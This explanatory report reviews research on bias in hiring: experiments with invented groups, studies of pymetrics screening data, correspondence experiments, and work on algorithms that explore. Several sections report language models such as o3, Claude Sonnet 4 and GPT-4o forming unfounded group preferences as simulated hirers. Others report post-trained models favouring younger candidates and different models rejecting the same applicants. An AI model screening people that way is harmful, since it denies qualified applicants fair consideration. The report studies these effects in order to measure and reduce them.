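Bai et al. then had 2,404 people play a game set in the imaginary Toma City, whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Players chose a partner for a small business 40 times and earned one cent whenever the partner helped. Afterwards they estimated how often each group would help in 100 tries. In the versions below, the right answer was 90 for every group.

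| How players met the groups | Best-rated | Second | Third | Worst-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, own choice | 86 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| Experiment 1, at random | 93 | 88 | 83 | 76 |
| Experiment 2, own choice | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Experiment 2, at random | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |
| Experiment 2, watching another player's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Experiment 2, the same choices with results in a different order | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 |

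The first experiment had 399 players in eight versions of the game. Those who chose for themselves picked their favourite group 22 times on average and their least favourite five times. The second experiment had 2,005 players, about 500 in each version. Players who watched somebody else's choices made slightly more uneven estimates than those who chose, so the error comes from the uneven sample of experience rather than a feeling of control.

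Players who met the groups at random also saw differences that weren't there. In the first experiment, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated groups was 44 points for players who chose and 17 for players who met the groups at random. The extra effect of choosing was smaller in the second, larger experiment, where the gaps were 32 and 22 points. So part of the error comes from how people judge small samples, even balanced ones.

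### Language models as hirers

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring version of the game. They presented the work at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2026, according to *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见*, a Chinese article by 快刀青衣 (2026).

The model plays a consultant to the mayor of Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, there is one vacancy and one applicant from each of the four groups. The model picks an applicant and gets immediate feedback on whether the hire succeeded. The success rate is 90% for every group in every job. The 20 occupations fall into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers and childcare aides rank high on only one.

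The researchers measured sorting with a stratification index. For each group, they calculated the entropy of its hires across the four job types, which measures how evenly the hires are spread, and subtracted it from the maximum of 2. The index is the average of the results. It is 0 if every group's hires are evenly spread and 2 if each group works in only one job type. Hiring at random gives about 0.25, because with only ten or so hires per group, the spread is somewhat uneven by chance.

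People who played the game in an earlier study scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. A group scores 0.84 if about 77% of its hires are in one type of job and the rest are spread evenly, and 1.39 if about 90% are in one type of job. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without explaining its reasoning. The lowest score among the leading models was 0.89.

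These preferences formed during the game. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to fill one vacancy at a time, with no history, the choices showed less sorting than random assignment produced in the full game. Which group ended up in which jobs also varied between runs, about as much as it did between human players. Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors, even though newer models tend to do better on standard tests of bias. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models infer more precisely from past results, which is unhelpful when those results were due to luck. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the trend matters more than the scores.

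The researchers tried many remedies, with very uneven results.

| Change | Effect on sorting |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason before answering | Small falls, often not statistically significant |
| More randomness in the model's output | No significant fall in three of the four models tested |
| Cutting every success rate to 10% | Large falls for some models, but only two combinations of model and prompt did better than random |
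| Asking for fairness or appealing to values | Partial and unreliable |
| A bonus for variety | Below random assignment for almost every model, though not Gemini |

Lower success rates make a hirer try more alternatives, because most choices fail. But when Wu and colleagues gave each job a more realistic rate, between 6% and 87%, the index for GPT-4o went back up to 0.82, or to 0.60 when the model reasoned first.

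Information about individuals helped too. In a similar game about settling refugees in cities, giving the model each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while giving it their hair colour and the shape of their tattoo lowered it by 0.42. This matters for real hiring, where a CV gives much more information about a person than the name of a group does.

The variety bonus gave 1 / (1 + k) points for hiring someone from a group with k earlier hires in the same type of job. A group's first hire in a type of job earned a full point, as much as a successful hire, and its eleventh earned 0.09. An incentive that large was likely to change the models' choices. The result shows that models can spread opportunities when the goal rewards it, but not that a modest incentive would be enough.

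The bonus doesn't lower the success rate when the groups are equal, but it did in a version Wu and colleagues tested where each group was suited to a different type of job. An employer usually doesn't know which case applies and has to explore to find out. A bonus designed for learning, like those researchers have tested on company data, could shrink as the evidence builds up. Wu and colleagues' bonus depends only on how often the model has already hired from a group, so it keeps rewarding variety even after the model has learned that a group does badly.

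快刀青衣 recommends using AI to widen the search for candidates and leaving the final decision to people. That may well reduce sorting, but people in the game still scored more than three times as high on sorting as random assignment did.

### Hirers who watch one another

Employers also learn from each other's hires. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, put ten hiring managers in a market with ten groups of candidates. Each manager saw only their own results in one version, while everyone saw every choice and result in the other. The managers were simulated hirers using Thompson sampling, copies of GPT-4o or human volunteers. The study used 2,000 volunteers in total.

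| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing when one group is best | Fall in evenness from sharing when all groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 2.1% more successes | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.8% more successes | 58% |
| People | 50 | 17% more successes | 49% |

Sharing results helped managers find the better group sooner when there was one. When all the groups were equal, sharing brought no more successes and made hiring much less even, as measured by entropy. Copies of GPT-4o that shared their results gave about 80% of jobs to a single group. Among people, one group got more than half of the final-round hires in over 78% of the markets. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the study, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern.

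The measure of evenness counts all ten managers' hires together. If each manager hired from only one group, but each had a different favourite, the market would count as perfectly even. So sharing may do harm more by giving all the managers the same favourite than by making any one of them narrow-minded. This is the monoculture that critics worry about, but here it arises without any common software. Managers who don't share also make mistakes, but a group that one of them overlooks can find work with another.

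A mistaken belief that all employers share can also become true in the way Coate and Loury describe. In their example, suppose that 80% of group B have trained, but a run of bad luck convinces every employer that fewer than half have. Employers start rejecting unclear results, and only 40% of the next generation train. If only one employer in ten made this mistake, training would still be worth $7,600 on average to a group B worker, and 76% would train. That employer's belief would stay false, and its competitors would hire the people it turned away.

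Gao and Bai also found that more exploratory strategies, a larger number of groups and optimistic starting beliefs all reduced the effect, but none removed it. The four-group example shows why optimism helps only to a limited extent. An employer that starts with Beta(9,1) expects every group to succeed 90% of the time. One success then raises a group's chance of the next job from 25% to only 27%, instead of the 40% it would reach without the optimistic start. But one failure is more surprising and cuts the chance to 7%.

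### What the games leave out

Researchers use invented groups to rule out existing prejudice, and give the groups equal success rates so that any preference is known to be a mistake. Both choices also make the games unlike a labour market. Real groups differ in schooling and experience, partly because of past discrimination, so an observer who sees uneven hiring in real data can't tell how much comes from bad luck early on. The experiments show that unequal treatment can arise without existing prejudice or a difference in success rates, but they don't estimate how much real unequal treatment arose this way.

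The groups in the games also never run out of members. All ten managers can hire from the same group in every round, whereas a real employer has to look elsewhere once the people it prefers have jobs. A group that makes up a tenth of the workforce can't fill 80% of all jobs, though it could fill most of the best ones.

The games' 90% success rate for everybody suits jobs that most applicants could do. In harder jobs, employers would be disappointed more often and so have more reason to try somebody new. Players in the games also learn at once, and without error, whether a hire succeeded, while a firm may wait a year for a manager's biased rating. Delay leaves an employer with even less to learn from, and biased ratings could sustain a false belief however many people the employer hired.

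### When past prejudice favours the excluded group

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that when employers learn only from the people they hire, software trained on a prejudiced manager's records can reverse the prejudice instead of inheriting it. The more the manager discriminates against a group, the more favourably the software may judge that group, an effect they call bias reversal.

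A prejudiced manager holds applicants from one group to a higher standard. Suppose that applicants with a certain CV would produce $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 or $100,000 a year, in equal numbers in both groups. The manager can tell at interview how much each applicant would produce, but the firm doesn't record the interviews. The manager hires anyone from group A who would produce at least $60,000, but insists on $80,000 from group B. The firm then trains a model whose inputs are each person's CV and group.

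| What the model learns to predict | People in the data | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Those hired | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Whether the manager would hire the person | All applicants | 75% | 50% |
| Output, with rejected applicants counted as zero | All applicants | $60,000 | $45,000 |

The first model rates group B higher, although applicants from the two groups are equally good. The other two rate it lower, as "bias in, bias out" would suggest. The manager is equally prejudiced in all three cases, and the models differ only in what they use the data to predict.

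Rambachan and Roth illustrate this with records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013, removing some searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained on what the searches found rated fewer African Americans as high risk, while a model trained to predict whom officers would search rated more of them as high risk.

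The hiring result holds only if the manager uses information that the model lacks and performance is measured without bias. The second condition often fails, since prejudiced managers may also give unfair ratings to the people they hire. Not all employers use models that predict performance, either. The vendor pymetrics trained its models to distinguish current employees from other people, which is closer to predicting whom a firm would hire than how well they would work. Without data on group membership, the effect can go in either direction, depending on how well other facts about a person reveal their group.

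The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the bandit experiments. A model can overrate group B only if the manager hired enough of its members to learn from. If the manager hired almost none, the firm has too little data on the group, like the player who has barely met the Weki.

Bias reversal can undermine affirmative action. If a manager in the example favours group B and hires every group B applicant with this CV, those hires will average $70,000, compared with $80,000 for group A. A model trained on those records will then rate group B lower. A firm that replaces such a manager with software could therefore unintentionally undo the policy, and perhaps more than undo it.

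A group's advantage from past prejudice may not last either. If the firm drops the interviews and hires everyone with this CV, new staff from both groups will produce $70,000 on average. That is $10,000 less than predicted for group A and $20,000 less than predicted for group B. A model retrained on the new staff alone would rate the groups equally, but a manager who remembers only that group B fell further short might rate it lower.

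## Are the same people rejected everywhere?

Most studies of hiring look at one employer at a time and don't follow the applicants it rejects. The vendor pymetrics gave each applicant the same ID across employers, so Bommasani and colleagues could follow them. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people sent 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, for work ranging from financial analysis to moving goods by hand. The researchers wanted to know whether the hiring models rejected some racial groups more often, and whether they repeatedly rejected the same individuals.

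Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could not block the results. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment on them, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### How pooling hid adverse impact

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues instead tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact on a group only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they calculated

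z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the higher and lower recommendation rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the rate for both groups together. The gap counts if z is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 65% of 400 white applicants and 50% of 40 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.77, but z is only 1.88, so the gap could be luck. With 400 Black applicants, z would be 4.3.

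With several hundred positions, some would fail even this test by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard that keeps false alarms to about 5% of the positions that fail. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 failed (the 10.6% given earlier). Without the stricter standard, 136 would have failed.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
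|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants were popular, so they received about a quarter of all applications from Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. When the researchers treated each combination of race and sex as a separate group, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This figure is partly due to the number of groups, because adverse impact is measured against the group with the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

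Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses an imaginary tool to explain the effect of pooling results across jobs. The tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60% of white applicants for either job, but 70% of Black applicants for the warehouse and 40% for finance. If equal numbers apply for each job, the pooled rates are 60% for white applicants and 55% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.92. In finance alone, the ratio is 0.67.

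Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that they found roughly this pattern. The pattern appears milder in the table, because only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. A minority of positions had large gaps that disadvantaged Black applicants, and pooling averaged them with many positions where the gaps were small or slightly favored Black applicants. If Black applicants had been recommended at the top group's rate in the 82 positions, their pooled rate would have risen from 52.5% to about 60%, above the 58.3% for white applicants.

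The gaps also varied by occupation. Among the positions the researchers could classify, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 sales positions. If employers followed the recommendations, such screening could push groups into different occupations even while overall rates looked similar.

The models were not given anyone's race or name, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may have learned to be more cautious than someone who has never missed a meal. The current employees whose play was used to build the models may also have come mostly from one group. Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

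About 60% of applicants did not give their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some adverse impact as a result, because many positions had too few people to test. The missing data could also have distorted the rates in either direction if applicants who withheld their race played differently from those who gave it.

### Turned down at every position

The models recommended 10% of people who applied to four positions for none of them. Among people who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. To judge whether this is high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if every decision were independent. For someone who applies to k positions with recommendation rates s₁ to s_k, the chance of rejection by all of them would be

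(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_k)

If hiring decisions were independent, the chance that one person is rejected at all k positions would equal the chance that k different people, each applying to one of those positions, are all rejected. If every position rejected 42% of applicants, the average in the data, 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected at all four, and 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected at all ten. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate, which changes these figures somewhat, but systemic rejection was more common than independence predicts at every number of applications.

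The main reason is probably that pymetrics judged people on the same evidence each time. Twelve of its games were the same for every position, and it stored the results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could be judged on those results by every client they applied to in that time. In 142 pairs of employers, the two shared at least one identical model, so an applicant to both could get exactly the same score twice. But few people applied to both employers in such a pair, so most of the excess came from different models that gave similar weight to the same behaviour.

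The excess doesn't show that the models shared mistakes, because good judges would also agree about weak candidates. Suppose that employers decide separately, and each rejects 20% of strong applicants and 64% of weak ones. If half the applicants are weak, the average rejection rate is still 42%, but 8.5% of people who apply to four employers are rejected by all four, compared with 3% if everyone were equally strong. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well gameplay predicts performance, so they can show that the outcomes are correlated but not how much of the correlation reflects real differences between applicants.

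The 4% figure for ten applications also represents only about 21 people, since about 84% of applicants applied only once and just 522 applied exactly ten times. Repeat applicants are not typical either, because people who get a job usually stop looking, which leaves a larger share of people whom the models had already rejected. The 10% figure for four applications is more reliable because it comes from nearly 36,000 applicants, but they are atypical for the same reason.

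### How many applications are enough?

A simulation addressed the problem that only some people keep applying. Because software can score anyone for any job, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and obtained results for 939. Every one of them was recommended by at least 52 models, or 11%.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then gave each person a more realistic list of models. It contained the models that had scored that person, plus any that had scored someone else who applied to the same positions. The average list had 145 models, although the average person had been scored by only 1.23. The researchers drew models at random from each list and measured the share of people rejected by every model drawn. That share fell below 0.1% once they drew 25 models, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent.

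People whom few models recommend would need many more applications. Someone recommended by only 52 of the 495 models has a 33% chance of being rejected by all ten models drawn at random, and a 6% chance with 25. Only 19 people in four years of data applied to 20 or more positions, so almost nobody applied to enough positions at this vendor's clients to be sure of a recommendation, which only puts an application in front of a human recruiter. Applying widely is still sensible advice, and applicants can also try employers that use other methods.

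### Large firms without a common vendor

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

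The racial gap in contacts varied widely from firm to firm. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms that almost certainly discriminated. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant who met prejudice at one firm could therefore hope for better treatment at another. For Black applicants, better treatment may still have involved some discrimination, since the data are consistent with every firm favouring white names at least slightly.

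Bommasani and colleagues used the same data to check whether systemic rejection is normal. They treated applications that shared a name and signals such as age and club membership as coming from one person, because Kline and colleagues seldom sent an identical application twice. They counted an application as rejected if the employer never made contact.

| Number of applications | Fictitious applicants | Rejected by all, if decisions were independent | Rejected by all, observed |
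|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Chance could explain the differences between the observed rates and those expected if employers decided independently. At ten applications, systemic rejection was about as common as at pymetrics (3.2% versus 4%), even though these employers ignored three in four applications and the pymetrics models rejected only two in five.

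Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Kline and colleagues wrote the applications to be equally appealing, which left hardly any weak candidates for employers to agree about. Real applicants differ in how appealing they are, so even firms with nothing in common would probably reject some of the same ones. A fairer test would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors.

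This is also not a comparison of hiring before and after algorithms. The fictitious applications went out between October 2019 and April 2021, in the middle of the pymetrics period, and some of the 108 firms probably used screening software. But Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little with the company that ran a firm's hiring website, which suggests that such software didn't cause the differences between firms.

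### When different models agree

Employers that buy from different vendors may still reject many of the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They simulated firms that each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random.

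Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, in which case the models were right to agree. But the models also made similar errors. When one rated a CV higher or lower than a human did, the others tended to do the same, and the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models had more similar errors.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of training at which models become alike. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers, which is called post-training. Bone and colleagues compared both versions of ten open models, each from a different developer. In every task, the model read descriptions of a vacancy and two candidates and chose whom to interview. The researchers wrote eight versions of one candidate,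 with a name that was Black or white and male or female, and a graduation date that implied an age under 35 or over 45. They covered 76 occupations that usually require a degree, and each model made 121,600 choices.

A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival. This happened to 5.6% of candidates with base models and 17.3% with post-trained ones. The figure would have been about 1% if each model had chosen at random, and about 50% if all ten had always agreed, because one of the two candidates has to lose.

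Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. The match between a candidate's skills, degree and job title and the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' choices and 16.5% in post-trained models' choices. With race, sex and age averaged out, the correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38 on average, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Post-training made each model more useful to an employer but also made the models reject the same people more often.

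Demographic bias explains the differences between groups. Among post-trained models, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight versions and differed mainly by age, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. All ten post-trained models favoured younger candidates, by 1 to 13 percentage points, and post-training had increased this bias in eight of them. Published versions of one model, Olmo, cover several stages of its post-training. Its age penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points in the stage that trained it on example answers. Its attention to qualifications also improved most in that stage.

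The human employers in the correspondence experiment penalised applicants over 40 by only 0.6 points. However, they could contact both members of a pair. The language models had to reject one, so a slight preference between two similar candidates could determine which one they rejected.

The 17.3% doesn't estimate how many people such software would shut out of work, because each candidate faced one rival for one job and might have beaten somebody else, and the profiles were only a few lines long. The figure also depends heavily on how the models are asked. When Bone and colleagues had them rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates were below 1% for base models and between 47% and 55% for post-trained ones, although older candidates still did worse. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip. Employers can now buy far more capable models, which may agree even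 more if accuracy makes models more alike, as Kim and colleagues found.

### Which groups do language models favour?

Only age bias has a clear direction. Eight of the ten post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured women, by up to 10 points, and several slightly favoured Black candidates. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern in an older model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which scored about 361,000 fictitious CVs for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100.

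| Compared with white men | Difference in score | Difference in the chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Averaging over men and women would have hidden most of the penalty for Black men, because Black women did better than any other group. Bone and colleagues also cite conflicting findings about women: Armstrong and colleagues (2024) found discrimination against them, while Wang and colleagues (2024) found the reverse.

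The studies used different models, jobs and prompts, any of which could change the result. Post-training alone changed which group IBM's Granite 4 favoured, from white candidates by 6.5 points in the base model to Black candidates by 1 point afterwards. An employer can't learn from the literature which groups its software will favour, so it has to test that software on the jobs it is filling.

If models are biased in different directions, a candidate who is disadvantaged at one firm may be favored at another, as women and men were in the correspondence experiment. If all models share a bias, the same candidates are disadvantaged at every firm that uses them. On present evidence, older applicants are most at risk of this.

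These experiments change only a name or date in a profile, so they test whether a model treats otherwise identical candidates differently. The pymetrics models were not given names and still recommended fewer Black applicants. A language model could likewise favour Black names slightly and yet recommend fewer Black applicants, for instance if it gave weight to unpaid internships that fewer of them could afford. A test with a single choice would also miss preferences that a model forms as it learns from its own hires, as models did in the games with invented groups.

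### Lost interviews and lost jobs

None of these studies observed who was eventually hired. If the number of jobs is fixed, systemic rejection by screening software doesn't mean that more people end up without work, only that some people keep failing at the first stage. Most applicants who pass that stage are rejected later anyway. The models recommended about 1,400 people for the average pymetrics position. If the employer had ten places, a recommended applicant had less than a 1% chance of getting one. At that rate, the 11,513 recommendations that Black applicants missed would have led to about 80 jobs for them, and each would have meant one fewer job for other applicants.

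*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), another experiment with fictitious CVs, cites Jarosch and Pilossoph (2019) for a similar warning about callbacks. Being denied an interview deprives someone of a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. But the paper also cites evidence that the gap between majority and minority applicants can be larger in job offers than in callbacks. Screening data could therefore understate the final gap as well as overstate it.

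In Kim and colleagues' simulations, sharing a model affected interviews and jobs differently. In the first simulation, it left the most people without an interview. In the second, 60 applicants competed for one job at each of 30 firms, so the number of jobs was the same whatever software the firms used. When all the firms used the same model, the people they hired got jobs they liked better and sending more applications helped less, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

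A fixed number of jobs doesn't weaken the racial findings in the same way. Adverse impact concerns how opportunities are divided between groups, and one group's share of the jobs can fall while total employment stays the same. We still don't know how much of the gap in recommendations became a gap in hiring.

The data don't show whether the people whom the models kept rejecting stayed out of work for longer or soon found jobs elsewhere. Finding out would require linking vendors' records to later employment. It would also help to know whether the rejected applicants could have done the work. Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare, which would begin to distinguish people the models misjudge from people unsuited to the job.

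## How much accuracy does wider access cost?

Letting a random few applicants past the first screen, as Bana recommends, doesn't reduce an employer's accuracy if its screen is no better than chance, but reduces it a good deal if the screen is nearly perfect. Other ways of widening access also reduce accuracy more when the current rule is better. It is more useful to compare wider access with how firms hire now, because they don't predict quality perfectly. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) point out in *Hiring as Exploration* that the fear of losing quality by hiring more widely assumes that they do.

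### A job test in 1,363 shops

*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studies an American retail chain that introduced a job test shop by shop between June 1999 and June 2000. Before the test, applicants filled in a paper form and talked to the manager. Once it was introduced, they also answered 100 personality questions on a computer. Managers still decided whom to hire, but they saw each applicant's score as red, yellow or green. Fewer than 1% of the people they hired came from the red group, the lowest-scoring quarter.

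Shops adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. The test raised median and mean tenure by 10 to 12%. Minority applicants scored significantly lower than white applicants, but the racial mix of hires didn't change, and tenure rose by similar amounts for both groups.

This is because a low average score hurts a group only if it is lower than managers already expected. Suppose equal numbers apply from two groups with average skills of 0 and −0.5, managers judge both groups correctly on average, and the firm hires one applicant in 11, as this chain did. The table uses Phelps's formula, with a skill variance of 1 in each group, to show what happens when a test halves the noise in the managers' information.

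| | Interview only | Interview and test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group A hired | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| Group B hired | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Group B's share of those hired | 21% | 24% |
| Average skill of those hired | 1.10 | 1.29 |

With the test, the firm gets better workers and group B gets slightly more of the jobs, because managers rely less on the group's average and more on what they know about each person. If the managers had wrongly believed the groups were equally skilled, the test would have reduced group B's share. If they had been too pessimistic about group B, the test would have raised its share by more.

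Autor and Scarborough note that earlier studies compared testing with an imaginary employer that ignored differences in productivity. That comparison makes a test look more harmful than it is. In their own data, the test was no more biased than the managers. This would also be true if both were equally biased, but they concluded from a simulation that neither was biased.

The chain's shops offered nearly identical jobs, so its average is informative. An average can mislead when jobs differ, as it did at pymetrics. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public-employment system in which overall parity hid disparities by salary, age and combinations of groups. The retail result also comes from short-lived jobs, with a median stay of 99 days. It shows that a firm can improve its predictions without narrowing access, but the test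 didn't widen access.

### Interviews by machine

In a more recent experiment, better information led to more job offers. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI phone interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test.

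| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about eight more people still in work a month after starting. A later version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) reports no decline in the productivity of those hired. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention advantage lasted up to four months.

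The AI asked its questions more consistently and covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviewers. Recruiters then gave the lowest of three scores to fewer applicants and the middle score to more, while the share with the top score barely changed. So the AI probably helped applicants who would have seemed weaker than they were in a hurried interview.

The number of offers could rise because this company accepted anyone above a certain standard instead of filling a fixed number of vacancies. Recruitment companies in the Philippines also compete for the same applicants, so some of the extra hires might have found similar work elsewhere.

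There is little evidence broken down by group. In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. These figures don't measure who got the jobs. Among applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI, and they had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person. But in the group assigned to the AI, about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, and 7% failed for technical reasons.

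Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, have better evidence on demographic groups. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from under-represented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores generally predicted applicants' employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. Those outcomes depend partly on other employers' prejudices, but prejudice against women would have made a tool that favoured women look less accurate.

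At an earlier stage of the same experiment, requiring applicants to record answers with nobody on the other end cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Recorded interviews put off many of the best qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete one. An employer that introduces recorded interviews and AI scoring together may therefore judge women more favourably but have fewer women complete the interview.

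### Paying to learn about applicants

An algorithm trained only on past results can improve accuracy while greatly narrowing access. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read the CVs and interviewed about 5% of applicants, and one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select later applicants for interviews. Both predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and updated their predictions as results came in.

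One algorithm simply chose the applicants with the best predictions. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, giving a person with characteristics x the score

p(x) + 1.96 · B(x)

where p(x) is the predicted chance of being hired and

B(x) = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x̄ is the average of the characteristics and V measures how much they vary in the data so far. The bonus is therefore large for people unlike those the algorithm has learned from. For a single rare trait that m earlier candidates had, B is about 1/√m, so the bonus halves each time m quadruples. An employer that doesn't value diversity can still use this rule purely to explore.

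| | Recruiters | Past results only | With uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviews needed for 100 hires | 1,000 | 313 | 370 |
| Of these, with Black or Hispanic applicants | 94 | 13 | 90 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming the same rates would hold with fewer interviews. The algorithm with the bonus did better than recruiters on both diversity and the hiring rate, but led to 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the other algorithm. If the firm used the improvement over recruiters' hiring rate to hold fewer interviews, the number of Black and Hispanic applicants it interviewed would hardly change, though each would have a better chance of being hired.

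The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because nobody knows how an applicant would have done in an interview that never took place. Li and colleagues mainly inferred this from similar applicants whom the firm did interview. They also used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. Among borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would interview, those with high scores from the bonus algorithm were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

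A greater weakness is that success here means receiving and accepting an offer from the firm's own managers. If those managers undervalue some groups, the algorithms learn to do so too. Performance ratings and promotions, available for a small number of workers, gave no sign that the algorithms chose worse workers than the recruiters.

The bonus algorithm also produced better hiring rates than the other algorithm did with quotas for each group. When it had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, it still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than recruiters did, although many of the interview places then went to Asian applicants with unusual backgrounds. In simulations in a 2020 draft of the paper, it adjusted faster when Black and Hispanic applicants became stronger, but more slowly when they became weaker. Exploration therefore makes selection less accurate when the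 people it brings in turn out to be less suitable.

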